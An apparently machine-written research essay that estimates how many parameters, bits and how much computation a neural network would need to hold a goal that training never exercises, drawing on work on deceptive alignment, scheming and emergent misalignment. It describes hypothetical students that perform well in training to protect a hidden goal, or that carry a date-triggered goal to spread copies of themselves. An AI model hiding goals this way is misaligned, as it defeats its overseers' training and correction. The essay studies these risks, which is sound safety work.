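# What it costs a neural network to carry a goal that training never uses

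## What is a goal that training never uses, and what could it cost?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters using an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, that runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the ones the developers wanted, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the difference. The measurement normally covers only outputs, so two networks that give identical outputs on every training example get the same score, even if their internal computations differ.

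That leaves room for content that has no visible effect during training, and AI safety researchers have worried about one kind in particular. A network could give every answer its developers want throughout training and still hold a goal of its own that shows in its behaviour only later, in circumstances that training never included. An *unexercised goal* is goal content that a model holds but that changes none of its outputs on any training input. How likely such a goal is depends partly on what it costs. A network has a finite number of parameters and can do only a finite amount of computation before it answers. Training may also favour some programs over others that score just as well. If an unexercised goal uses up something scarce, training will tend to remove it or never build it, but a goal that costs nothing can stay.

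### Training a student to imitate an overseer

The question is clearest in *distillation*, where developers train a student model only to reproduce the outputs of a larger or slower teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible answers. They showed how much information those probabilities carry by cutting the training data for a speech model to 3 percent. Test accuracy fell from 58.9 to 44.5 percent when the model trained on only the correct label for each example, but only to 57.0 percent when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Developers now use distillation widely for language models, though *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) warns that direct imitation can also pass on the teacher's errors. When a student trains on probabilities, a goal that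 training never uses has to leave all of them unchanged, not just the top answer.

The teacher can also be a human with several copies of the student as assistants. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to train models on tasks too hard for a human to demonstrate or judge. Given a question, the human picks out a useful subquestion, which a copy of the student answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the human composes a final answer, and the student trains to predict that answer from the original question alone. As the student improves, its copies improve too, which makes the teacher better. An *amplified overseer* is a human or model with extra time, helpers or copies of this kind. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points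 in a graph, with a hand-coded routine in the human's place. The students learned the puzzles at worst modestly more slowly than students trained on the true answers.

The student never sees the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may therefore solve a task in an entirely different way from the human, which they count as a strength because working piece by piece can be very inefficient. This freedom also leaves room for a goal that training never uses, because the training signal does not specify how the student should arrive at its answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats this as a separate problem, since the overseer's answers may be good while the model that imitates them pursues something else. As a check, he proposes having the overseer inspect the student at intervals for signs of deception.

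In recent work on assisted overseers, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses the same strong model as teacher and student, but gives only the teacher a weaker critic's comments. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) shows how imitation acts on visible differences. Small students learning multi-step tasks first overtook their larger teacher, then lost much of the lead as distillation continued, because training gradually suppressed successful choices that the teacher disfavoured. A goal that changed the student's answers would come under the same pressure. An unexercised goal, by definition, doesn't change them, so any pressure on it has to come from somewhere else.

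### How a network could have a goal at all

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it searches for nothing, so it is not an optimizer. A route planner is. Gradient descent could in principle produce a network that runs such a search itself, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer and which goes here by the plainer name *learned optimizer*. There are then two objectives in play: the one by which training scores the network, and the one by which the network scores its own options. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation like this:

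$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for the policy, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the training objective, O_base. The internal objective, O_mesa, affects that choice only through the policy it produces, so training scores two internal objectives equally if they lead to the same policy on the training inputs. In one of the paper's examples, every door in a set of training mazes is red. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things then behave alike until someone paints a door blue.

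The formula assumes a network that computes the best policy for a clearly stored objective, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative. They also leave open whether a network needs internal search to have a coherent goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, an assessment of whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, takes seriously the possibility that a network's goals are a tangle of heuristics and habits of attention that aren't stored separately from the rest of the network. This would make the cost harder to estimate, because one can try to work out the size of a separately stored goal, but if the goal is spread through the same parameters that do the useful work, it may not be clear what removing it would mean.

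### Consulted goals and dormant goals

A network can hold an unexercised goal in two quite different ways, and they need not cost the same.

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. One candidate wants control of the business for his own purposes. He does excellent work because, each time he faces a decision, he consults his private plan and concludes that he should please the heir. His goal is a *consulted goal*. A network has such a goal when its computation reads the goal on every input and gives the answers that training rewards as a means to achieving it.

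In the simplest cases, a consulted goal involves no deceit. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well while the floor is the easiest place to get dust, but goes wrong when it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil instead.

The case that worries them most is a goal that takes account of training itself. In their toy example, an agent moves around a small grid for five episodes. Training scores it on reaching corner A, while its own objective counts visits to corner B over all five episodes. Training can alter the agent after each of the first two episodes, but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three.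 An agent that searches for the five-episode plan with the most visits to B will therefore go to A during training. This requires a lot of the network, because its objective has to extend across changes to its parameters, and it has to represent both what training selects for and the prospect that the selection will end.

A *dormant goal*, by contrast, depends on a condition that is never met during training. It is like a shop assistant's plan to open a bakery if she ever wins the lottery. She serves customers well out of habit, and the plan plays no part in it. In a network, the condition could be a date later than any in the training questions. Hubinger and colleagues mention a condition that is harder to meet by accident, the appearance of the prime factors of a very large published number. Nobody can compute those factors during training, but someone might later.

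One way to tell a consulted goal from a dormant one is to imagine deleting it. Without his private plan, the manager would no longer have a reason to do good work, whereas the assistant who gave up on her bakery would serve the next customer exactly as before. A consulted goal "changes no outputs" only compared with a different network that gives the overseer's answers directly, so training would have to replace the goal, not just remove it. A small parameter change that damaged a dormant goal would not change the training score.

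Whether training uses a goal can change during training. Carlsmith notes that a network might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Gradient descent could then fix the stored conclusion in place and remove the goal that produced it. The definition also excludes conduct such as slipping flaws into code written during training, because the model's outputs then differ from the overseer's and training can act on the difference.

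### Three possible charges

Hubinger and colleagues consider what happens to a model's objective once its behavior is directed entirely at meeting the demands of training. The objective is then largely irrelevant to the outputs, so there is little pressure to change it apart from random drift and any penalties on computation time or description length that training implies. Drift could alter the goal without making the network any less likely to have one. An unused goal could still burden the network in three ways, by adding computation time, by lengthening the network's description, and by taking up some of its limited parameters.

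A goal takes up *parameters*, because the network has to store the goal itself and perhaps also a condition and some machinery for acting on it. Those parameters could have stored something that improves imitation instead. How much room a goal needs is a separate question from whether a capable student would have the planning machinery anyway, and the two have very different answers.

A goal could also take up some of the *computation per answer*. A typical network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which needs the result of the one before. The *serial depth* is the number of steps that must run one after another. If the network uses some of those steps to read a goal and work out that imitation serves it, fewer remain for the question itself.

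The remaining possibility is that the goal makes the network less probable under a *prior*, meaning a tendency of training to favour some programs over others that fit the data equally well. In his talk, Hubinger gives the example of an image classifier trained only on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. It could sort them equally well by colour or by shape, but it reliably sorts by colour. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to programs with a shorter *description length*, the number of bits needed to write them down in some fixed language. A *speed prior* gives more weight to programs that compute less. If training behaves like either one, an unused goal could make a network less probable without reducing its accuracy.

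### A cost in reward or a built-in preference

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that simplicity and speed can influence training. In the first, which he calls "contributors to reward", gradient descent selects only for good scores, so a compact goal helps only because it frees parameters that the network can use to score better. (He uses "reward" loosely for whatever signal the training process feeds back, which for an imitator is how closely it matches what it imitates.) In the second, "extra criteria", gradient descent selects for good scores and also for simplicity or speed, independently of their effect on scores.

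A cost in reward depends on scarcity, so it should be largest in a small network with little capacity to spare. It could vanish in a large network with spare parameters, or wherever training has *slack*, meaning that it leaves small inefficiencies unpunished. Carlsmith suggests that this cost may matter more early in training, when the network has few useful structures. A built-in preference doesn't require scarcity, so it could continue to act after the student matches the overseer perfectly. Developers may create some of this preference deliberately, for example by adding an explicit penalty on the parameters.

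Carlsmith reports Hubinger's objection that comparing scores with preferences held fixed and comparing preferences with scores held fixed are two perspectives on the same question. Carlsmith is not convinced. If a buyer hunts hard for the cheapest house but also has other tastes that nobody understands well, Carlsmith would predict the purchase by looking at the prices. That seems right as long as the prices differ. With unexercised goals, the scores, which correspond to the prices, may be equal or so close that the poorly understood preferences decide the outcome. The built-in preference is then the only thing left to examine.

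### A student with 8 billion parameters

Our example is a student network with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the same dimensions as the 8B model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the width of the Llama 3.1 version as 4,096, meaning that each layer passes 4,096 numbers to the next for every token, or word fragment, of text. The student's teacher is an amplified overseer, one human who may spend an hour on a question and ask copies of the student subquestions. The student has to match the overseer's answer without writing out any reasoning first.

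A block of one million parameters is 0.0125 percent of the network's total, while a single layer is about 3 percent of its serial depth. A goal that fits easily into the parameters could still take substantial capacity from the real work if it delayed that work by even one layer. It might take almost none if that layer had enough spare width to handle the goal alongside the question.

Three versions of this student could assign the same probabilities to every answer on every training question. The plain version computes what the overseer would answer and outputs it. The consulted version has the goal of getting as many machines as possible to run copies of it. On each question, it works out that matching the overseer serves this goal, then computes the same answer. The dormant version works like the plain one but also has the consulted version's goal, triggered only by a date that never comes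 up in training.

The consulted version replaces part of the plain one, so it could need more or fewer resources overall. Hubinger and colleagues think that a model of this type probably needs more computation, though they cannot estimate how much, but that it might have a shorter description because it can infer parts of the training objective from its inputs instead of storing them. The dormant version only adds to a program that was already complete. The resources each version would need are given below as hypotheses to test.

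| Charge | Consulted goal | Dormant goal |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The goal and the step from goal to imitation, less whatever they replace | The goal, its condition, and any machinery that nothing else uses |
| Computation per answer | Paid on every input, to read the goal and derive the answer from it | Only the check of the condition, unless the network runs the rest regardless |
| Simplicity prior | Unclear in direction; possibly a discount | A lower probability, by the length of what was added |
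| Speed prior | A lower probability, if deriving the answer takes extra steps | Little or no effect if the check is cheap |

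## How many bits does it take to specify a goal?

The dormant version of the student has the goal of getting as many machines as possible to run copies of it. Defining that goal from scratch would require explaining what a machine is, what it means to run a program, and when one program counts as a copy of another. But people ask the overseer about computers, so a student that predicts the overseer's answers must already represent these concepts somewhere. The specification of its goal can be short because it only has to refer to them. A goal specification that refers to a concept the model already represents, instead of describing it again, is a *pointer*.

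Hubinger's 2022 talk relies on a toy model that makes this precise. As Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, describes it, the length of a model's algorithm is roughly a sum of three terms:

$$L(\text{model}) \approx L(\text{world model}) + L(\text{search procedure}) + L(\text{goal})$$

A network's world model is its picture of how things work. The toy model assumes that every network has the same world model and search procedure, and differs only in its goal. According to the pointer argument, specifying the goal then takes very few bits, because the world model already contains the concepts the goal refers to. In a forum comment, Eli raises a similar question about brains, asking whether a mammal-like brain that aimed directly at spreading its genes would be smaller than a human brain, which spreads genes as a side effect of pursuing other things. Eli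 tentatively guesses that roughly none of the difference in size would come from the goals.

### A million parameters, or fifty bits

Carlsmith estimates the last term. He gives two bounds on how much a network could save by having the simplest possible goal instead of the one its developers intend.

His starting point is that models like GPT-4 seem to represent a very large number of complex human concepts with something like a trillion parameters. Suppose that at most 1 percent of those parameters go to concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept gets at most

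$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6}$$

parameters. A network that left honesty out of its goal entirely, in favour of something that took a single parameter, would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of its capacity. Both inputs are guesses. Carlsmith considers the estimate quite conservative and notes that an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. At that count, the figure would fall to 20,000 parameters per concept. The division gives an average, though, and honesty could cost more than the average concept. It also assumes that each concept has parameters to itself, whereas networks often use the same ones for many concepts. With the same proportions, the 8-billion-parameter student would spend 8,000 parameters on a concept.

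This bound applies to the bits needed to represent the concept from scratch. The student needs that representation whatever its goal is, because it can't predict how the overseer will judge an evasive answer without some representation of honesty. Carlsmith, following a point by Hubinger and others, says what matters is how many extra bits the model needs to pursue something it already understands.

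To bound the number of extra parameters, Carlsmith supposes that the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, any of which could become a goal. Each concept could have its own string of 50 zeros and ones, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the pointer to the intended goal is roughly average in length and the network uses one parameter per bit, then pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest goal available. In a trillion-parameter model, that is one parameter in 20 billion. The bound depends on the network having a reasonably efficient code, and Carlsmith expects the details of the argument to get tricky.

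Fifty bits is more than the student needs to pick out one concept, but too few to specify its whole goal. An 8-billion-parameter network can't have learned 2^50 separate concepts, since that would be about 140,000 for every parameter. Picking one entry from a vocabulary the size of the dictionary takes only 19 bits. The student's goal combines several concepts (machines, running, copying and the student itself) with an instruction to make a count as large as possible. Ten pointers of 50 bits each, or 500 bits in total, would be more than enough to specify it.

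Carlsmith's bound is also on the difference between two goals, so it suits the consulted version of the student. The dormant version replaces nothing, so it needs bits for the whole pointer and for its trigger. The trigger can be short, since 16 bits are enough to specify any day in the next century if the student already has some way of telling the date.

### What a bit costs in parameters

Carlsmith assumes one parameter per bit for convenience. Researchers have since trained networks on data whose exact information content they know, to measure how much information a network's parameters can store.

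Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on English sentences about invented people. Each person had a name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, nearly all drawn at random. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it could be storing, then divided that by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of widths, depths and dataset sizes when each fact was presented 1,000 times during training. With 100 presentations, it fell to 1 bit. When each useful fact still appeared 100 times but seven-eighths of the training data was irrelevant text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20.

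Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be predicted better by memorizing them. They measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the strings. As they enlarged the dataset, the total savings rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. In a later, similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), networks memorizing random labels stored only 0.78 bits per parameter, but this is the amount they achieved, not the most they could hold.

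| What the network stored | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 14 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 25 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 50 |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 64 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times, mixed with seven times as much irrelevant text | 0.05 | 1,000 |

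At 2 bits per parameter, a 50-bit goal takes up the storage of 25 of the student's 8 billion parameters, or one part in 320 million. The ten-pointer version takes up the storage of 250. For comparison, each invented biography contains about 47 bits besides the name, including 16 for the birth date. If the student used all its parameters to store biographies, it could hold about 340 million, and adding a 50-bit goal would displace roughly one.

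These experiments measured how compactly networks store facts and random strings, not goals. The training score always depended on the stored content, which is why the network stored it so compactly. A dormant goal doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't push the network to store it compactly, or at all. A goal also has to steer what the network does, whereas a fact only has to be recalled when someone asks for it. The rates show how little room 50 bits could occupy, but gradient descent might use much more room to store the same goal.

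### How small a change can redirect a network

Experiments with *adapters* come closer to the question, because they change what a network does. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that developers train while they freeze the original network. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and its smallest standard form has rank 1. It changes a weight matrix W, one of the large tables of parameters that make up a layer, like this:

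$$W' = W + \mathbf{b}\,\mathbf{a}^{\top}$$

The adapter uses the vector **a** to reduce the layer's input to one number, then multiplies the vector **b** by that number and adds the result to the layer's output. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video models, describes this as pushing the network's internal state in one fixed direction by an amount that depends on the input. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the student, the two vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total, about one millionth of the network.

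Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that an adapter this small can produce *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model grade the answers. The rate of misaligned answers jumped soon after this training began.

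The effect was unstable. When Rao and colleagues switched to training the model on safe financial advice, about 40 examples removed most of the misalignment, and it did not return even when they went back to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. A single direction can change a model's conduct across many topics, but part of what looked like a change in values may have been a response to the length of the answers.

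There is also evidence that the adapter selects something already in the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used models' internal activity on the test questions before narrow training to predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the effect to a "toxic persona" feature. If a network has already learned such a persona from its training text, a few thousand parameters only have to strengthen it. However, one direction in one layer doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. In *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, adapting a single layer of a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned it, but adding a fixed vector derived from that adapter to the original model only partly reproduced the effect.

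### Thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter has to write out whole vectors, so its size depends on the width of the network. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way around this that resembles a pointer. They first split each weight matrix into its most important input and output directions and froze these. The only thing left to train was a short list of numbers v₁ to v_u that determines how to recombine them:

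$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Many layers can share the same list, so the total can be as small as one number.

With 13 trained numbers, which fit in 26 bytes (208 bits), the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two baselines. In its main comparison, the model scores 76 percent before training. In its results table, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2 percent before training and 91.8 after training 13 numbers. The average over six maths benchmarks is better evidence. Training 13 numbers raised that average from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from retraining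 the whole model, which reached 55.2.

Larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance. This fits the pointer argument, since a larger network contains more for an update to point to.

These results all used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model to imitate worked solutions, it reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120. They suggest that a model learning by imitation has to absorb every detail of the demonstrations, whether or not it matters to the answer. The student in our example learns by imitation, so its training stores far more than 26 bytes in its parameters. If their explanation is right, however, the extra information records details of the teacher's answers, which an unexercised goal doesn't change.

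The paper suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions, so the result doesn't show that 208 bits can install a new ability. Qwen models may also have met similar problems in their original training. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and all the tests were in maths. The pointer argument allows for the network already holding the relevant content, because a pointer is supposed to refer to something already there. But this training selected a way of working through problems. The experiment doesn't test whether a network also contains a ready-made disposition to pursue a chosen outcome, which a few bits could aim at anything the network has a concept for.

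The 208 bits also fully describe the change only for someone who has the rest of the recipe, including the split matrices and the random P's. Adding the result to the weights alters a great many of them slightly. Ordinary gradient descent has no such recipe. The count of 13 measures how much information the change contains, which can be much less than the capacity it uses in the network.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information of this kind directly. They define the complexity of a task T, for someone who already has a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

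$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Nobody can compute this minimum, so researchers search for short programs by several methods and use the shortest one found as an upper limit. A program may contain compressed training examples, an adapter or a prompt. For some tasks in maths, translation and instruction following, programs as small as 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) gave strong performance. That is 24,000 times Carlsmith's 50 bits, but at 2 bits per parameter it would take up only 600,000 parameters, less than 0.01 percent of the student model's total.

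Their comparison of models at different stages of training is a bigger problem for the pointer argument. After pretraining, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of text, models could already do the tasks well, but reaching their best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After further training, much shorter programs reached the same performance. So a network can contain what a task requires and still need a very long program to make use of it. The same could be true of goals, in which case the length of a pointer would depend on how accessible earlier training happened to make the concept. These figures probably overstate the number of bits needed to specify a goal alone, because doing a task well takes more than having the right goal.

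### A network may have nowhere to put a pointer

Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits assumes that the network has a *goal slot*, a place that holds the goal, and separate machinery that will pursue whatever the slot contains. The 50 bits specify only the slot's contents. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this model, and *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that criticizes his report, argues that training is unlikely to produce such a network.

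The essay's objection, quoting the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. A network that specializes can drop the information and take the shortcuts. A bus driver needs to know only one route, but a satnav that has to find routes between any two addresses needs a map of the whole country. You can redirect the satnav by typing in a new address only because it already has that map.

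This is a good reason not to take the slot for granted. How much it matters for the student depends on what people ask the overseer. A student that only answers questions about chess has little use for machinery that could serve other goals. But if people ask how to cure a disease, win a lawsuit and move a factory, the student has to work out how to achieve many kinds of goals, and it may need the general machinery just to match the overseer. The pointer would then add few bits, because the student would already have the machinery to answer the questions.

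The essay's own view is that a network learns habits, each active in certain contexts, and that people describe the habits as a goal when this sums them up well. A new goal would then be a new set of habits, but storing them need not take many bits. Suppose the goal consists of 10,000 habits, each stored as a 50-bit pointer to a situation and another to a response. This comes to a million bits, or 500,000 parameters at 2 bits each, which is about 0.006 percent of the student's parameters.

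It is harder to explain how this kind of goal would get into the network. Gradient descent builds a habit by strengthening it on examples where it helps, so it doesn't strengthen a habit that is never active during training. A habit that is active and changes the network's answers isn't part of an unexercised goal. An unexercised goal made of habits would therefore have to consist of habits that training built for other purposes and that happen to combine into something dangerous in new circumstances. Such a goal would take up no extra capacity, but nobody could choose its content by setting 50 bits.

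Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. If they are right, "the number of bits in the student's goal" has no definite value. One could still ask how large a change would make the student try to copy itself onto other machines after a certain date, and that is the question developers have reason to care about.

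### Pointing at a concept can cost more than naming it

A 50-bit string can specify a concept only if there is a way to look the string up. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the model stores pleasure at location 15 and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at location 125,355. These locations take 4 and 17 bits to write down, so the more obscure goal needs only 13 more bits. However, he sees no strong reason why a concept that takes more parameters to represent should also be harder to point to.

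Real networks aren't known to contain a numbered list like this. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal state. Writing down a direction in the student takes 4,096 numbers, over 160 times the 25 parameters of the 50-bit estimate. If several layers each need their own direction, that count is multiplied by the number of layers. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained one such vector for each of 16 layers in a 4-billion-parameter model, which took 40,960 numbers, or about 0.001 percent of the model.

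A network might avoid most of the bits needed to specify a goal by reusing parameters it already has. Carlsmith thinks gradient descent may be able to repurpose the parameters that represent a concept so that the concept starts to guide behaviour. The student presumably has parameters that detect when a question is about copying software, and a goal could use them without containing a second description of copying. Such a pointer to an existing concept plausibly takes few bits, but Carlsmith says it is very uncertain how few.

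Pointing at an internal score is also different from pursuing what the score is supposed to measure. The essay against counting arguments describes a hypothetical hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many treatment plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its explicit objective, "minimize this output", takes almost no space to specify. But a more exhaustive search would turn up plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never performing surgery, rather than a clever strategy for avoiding lawsuits. Similarly, a pointer to the student's detector for copying might lead the student to seek whatever sets off the detector instead of actual copies. The example doesn't rule out coherent pursuit in a network whose world model can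 tell the difference, but that network would need a pointer to the right thing, and the 50-bit estimate assumes that such a pointer exists.

### Goals that need a long description

Some goals seem to have no short description. Carlsmith notes that much of the discussion of simplicity assumes that human values are complicated, so that a network with the values its developers intend would need a much longer goal specification than one whose goal is just to make copies of itself. But the intended goal can also be short, as when developers train a model to collect gold coins. Carlsmith also reports that Hubinger and others consider "minimize next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

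A goal can take few bits to specify even when the values it refers to are complicated. The student has to predict what the overseer will say about fairness, cruelty and broken promises, so it must already have a detailed model of what the overseer cares about. A goal of "what the overseer would approve of" can refer to that model in a few bits, however many parameters the model takes up. The model's errors carry over to the goal, and correcting them could take a long list of exceptions. A goal that training never uses won't interfere with training even without these corrections. For example, the dormant student's concept of a copy may be too vague to determine whether a retrained version of itself counts, and it can stay vague because no training question depends on the answer. Whether a network is more likely to have a shorter goal depends on how strongly training favours short programs.

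## What does the planning that serves a goal cost, and would the model have it anyway?

The student may need only a few hundred bits to store the goal of getting machines to run copies of it, but it can't act on that goal unless it can also work out which actions lead to more copies. *Planning machinery* is the parameters and computation that turn a goal and a picture of the world into actions. Hubinger's toy model gives every network the same search procedure, so its comparison leaves out the parameters and computation that planning requires. If some networks have no planning machinery, the pointer argument accounts for only the smallest part of what a network needs to have a goal.

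The usual answer is that the student needs planning machinery anyway. Its overseer makes plans, so the student has to plan too if it is to match the overseer's answers, and it can use the same machinery for any other goal without adding to it.

### One planner, several goals

A forum post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, shows the borrowing in pseudocode. An honest model and two deceptive ones have the same knowledge of the outside world and call the same planning routine, which proposes actions, simulates their outcomes, scores the outcomes against an objective and returns the best action. The honest model gives the routine an objective that suits the task. One deceptive model, which corresponds to our consulted student, gives it the simplest objective available and has it plan for the training task and the outside world together. The other, which corresponds to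 the dormant student, first checks whether it has left training and changes the objective only if it has. The dormant version adds only a check and an objective, however long the shared routine is. The post concludes that training would still disfavour both deceptive models, mainly because of the computation they need.

If people ask the overseer for many kinds of plan, such as how to move a factory or win a lawsuit, the student may need a planner that accepts a new goal with every question. To use this planner, the dormant version needs its goal, its date condition and a link. Once the date arrives, the link has to put the copying goal where the asker's goal normally goes and make the resulting plan determine the student's output. If a change as small as a rank-1 adapter could make the link, it would need very few parameters, though nobody has shown that it could. The consulted version needs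 a link from "more copies" to "match the overseer". Making that link takes planning, which a student that can plan for other people's goals could probably do.

Now suppose that people only ask the student for capital cities, spellings and unit conversions. Habits and stored facts are enough to match the overseer, so the student has no planner that the goal could use. The dormant version would need a whole planner of its own, and gradient descent would not favor building one because no training answer would use it. The consulted version would use its planner, but only to work out that it should give the answers the plain version looks up, and that planner would take up parameters that could have stored more facts.

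In an intermediate case, a student trained on chess questions might plan very well, but a planner that works only with chess pieces can't help get software onto other machines. The goal can be served only by planning abilities the student already has, so how much more must be added depends on how varied the overseer's questions are.

### A student that imitates a search

In the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a neural network learns from a slower planner, a search that tries out lines of play. The network suggests which moves to explore, and the program plays the move that the search visited most often. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that developers train the move-choosing part of the network to predict how often the search visited each move. This is distillation from a teacher that uses the student as an assistant, much as the amplified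 overseer does.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without the search. It is still at least as strong as a network that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2024, whose play arguably approaches grandmaster level. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller version of it does not. The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so they could replace one square's values with those from a slightly altered position. The effect was unusually large for the square the player would move to after making the first move and seeing the opponent's reply. In one layer, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 percent. They also trained a *probe*, a small model that reads information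 out of a network's internal values, and it identified that later move with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play.

So imitating a planner can produce a student that plans, but this doesn't mean imitation always requires planning. The smaller network could also solve most of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues discarded, and they don't claim that the larger one looks ahead in every position. Planning seems to help mainly on hard cases, and an overseer who spends an hour on a question presumably supplies many of those.

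Sandmann and colleagues found a complication for any goal that would use a network's existing planner. They read off the move the network would have chosen after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which it had the right move at some point but then dropped it. Its look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 63 percent of them, the right move remained the network's top choice until its final feed-forward step. The later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones, and when the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to counter this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

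A planner can therefore find the best move without the network playing it. Our dormant student might work out how to spread its copies and still give an ordinary helpful answer, because the habits it learned for imitation control the output. In chess, training at least discourages habits from overriding the plan, since the search would have put nearly all its weight on the right move. Training would not teach the student to override its habits for a goal that training never uses. The link from plan to output could easily require more of the network than the goal itself.

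### How large is a planner?

The best measurements come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained networks on the puzzle by reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning algorithm. Their main network has three layers, which run three times before each move.

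In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the expected pushes from a network of the same design, and drew them as arrows on the board. The arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started on a route that was blocked, then formed a longer one. They could also steer the network by altering this plan, so the network was acting on it.

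| Network | Parameters | Serial depth per move | Size relative to our student | Part known to represent the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
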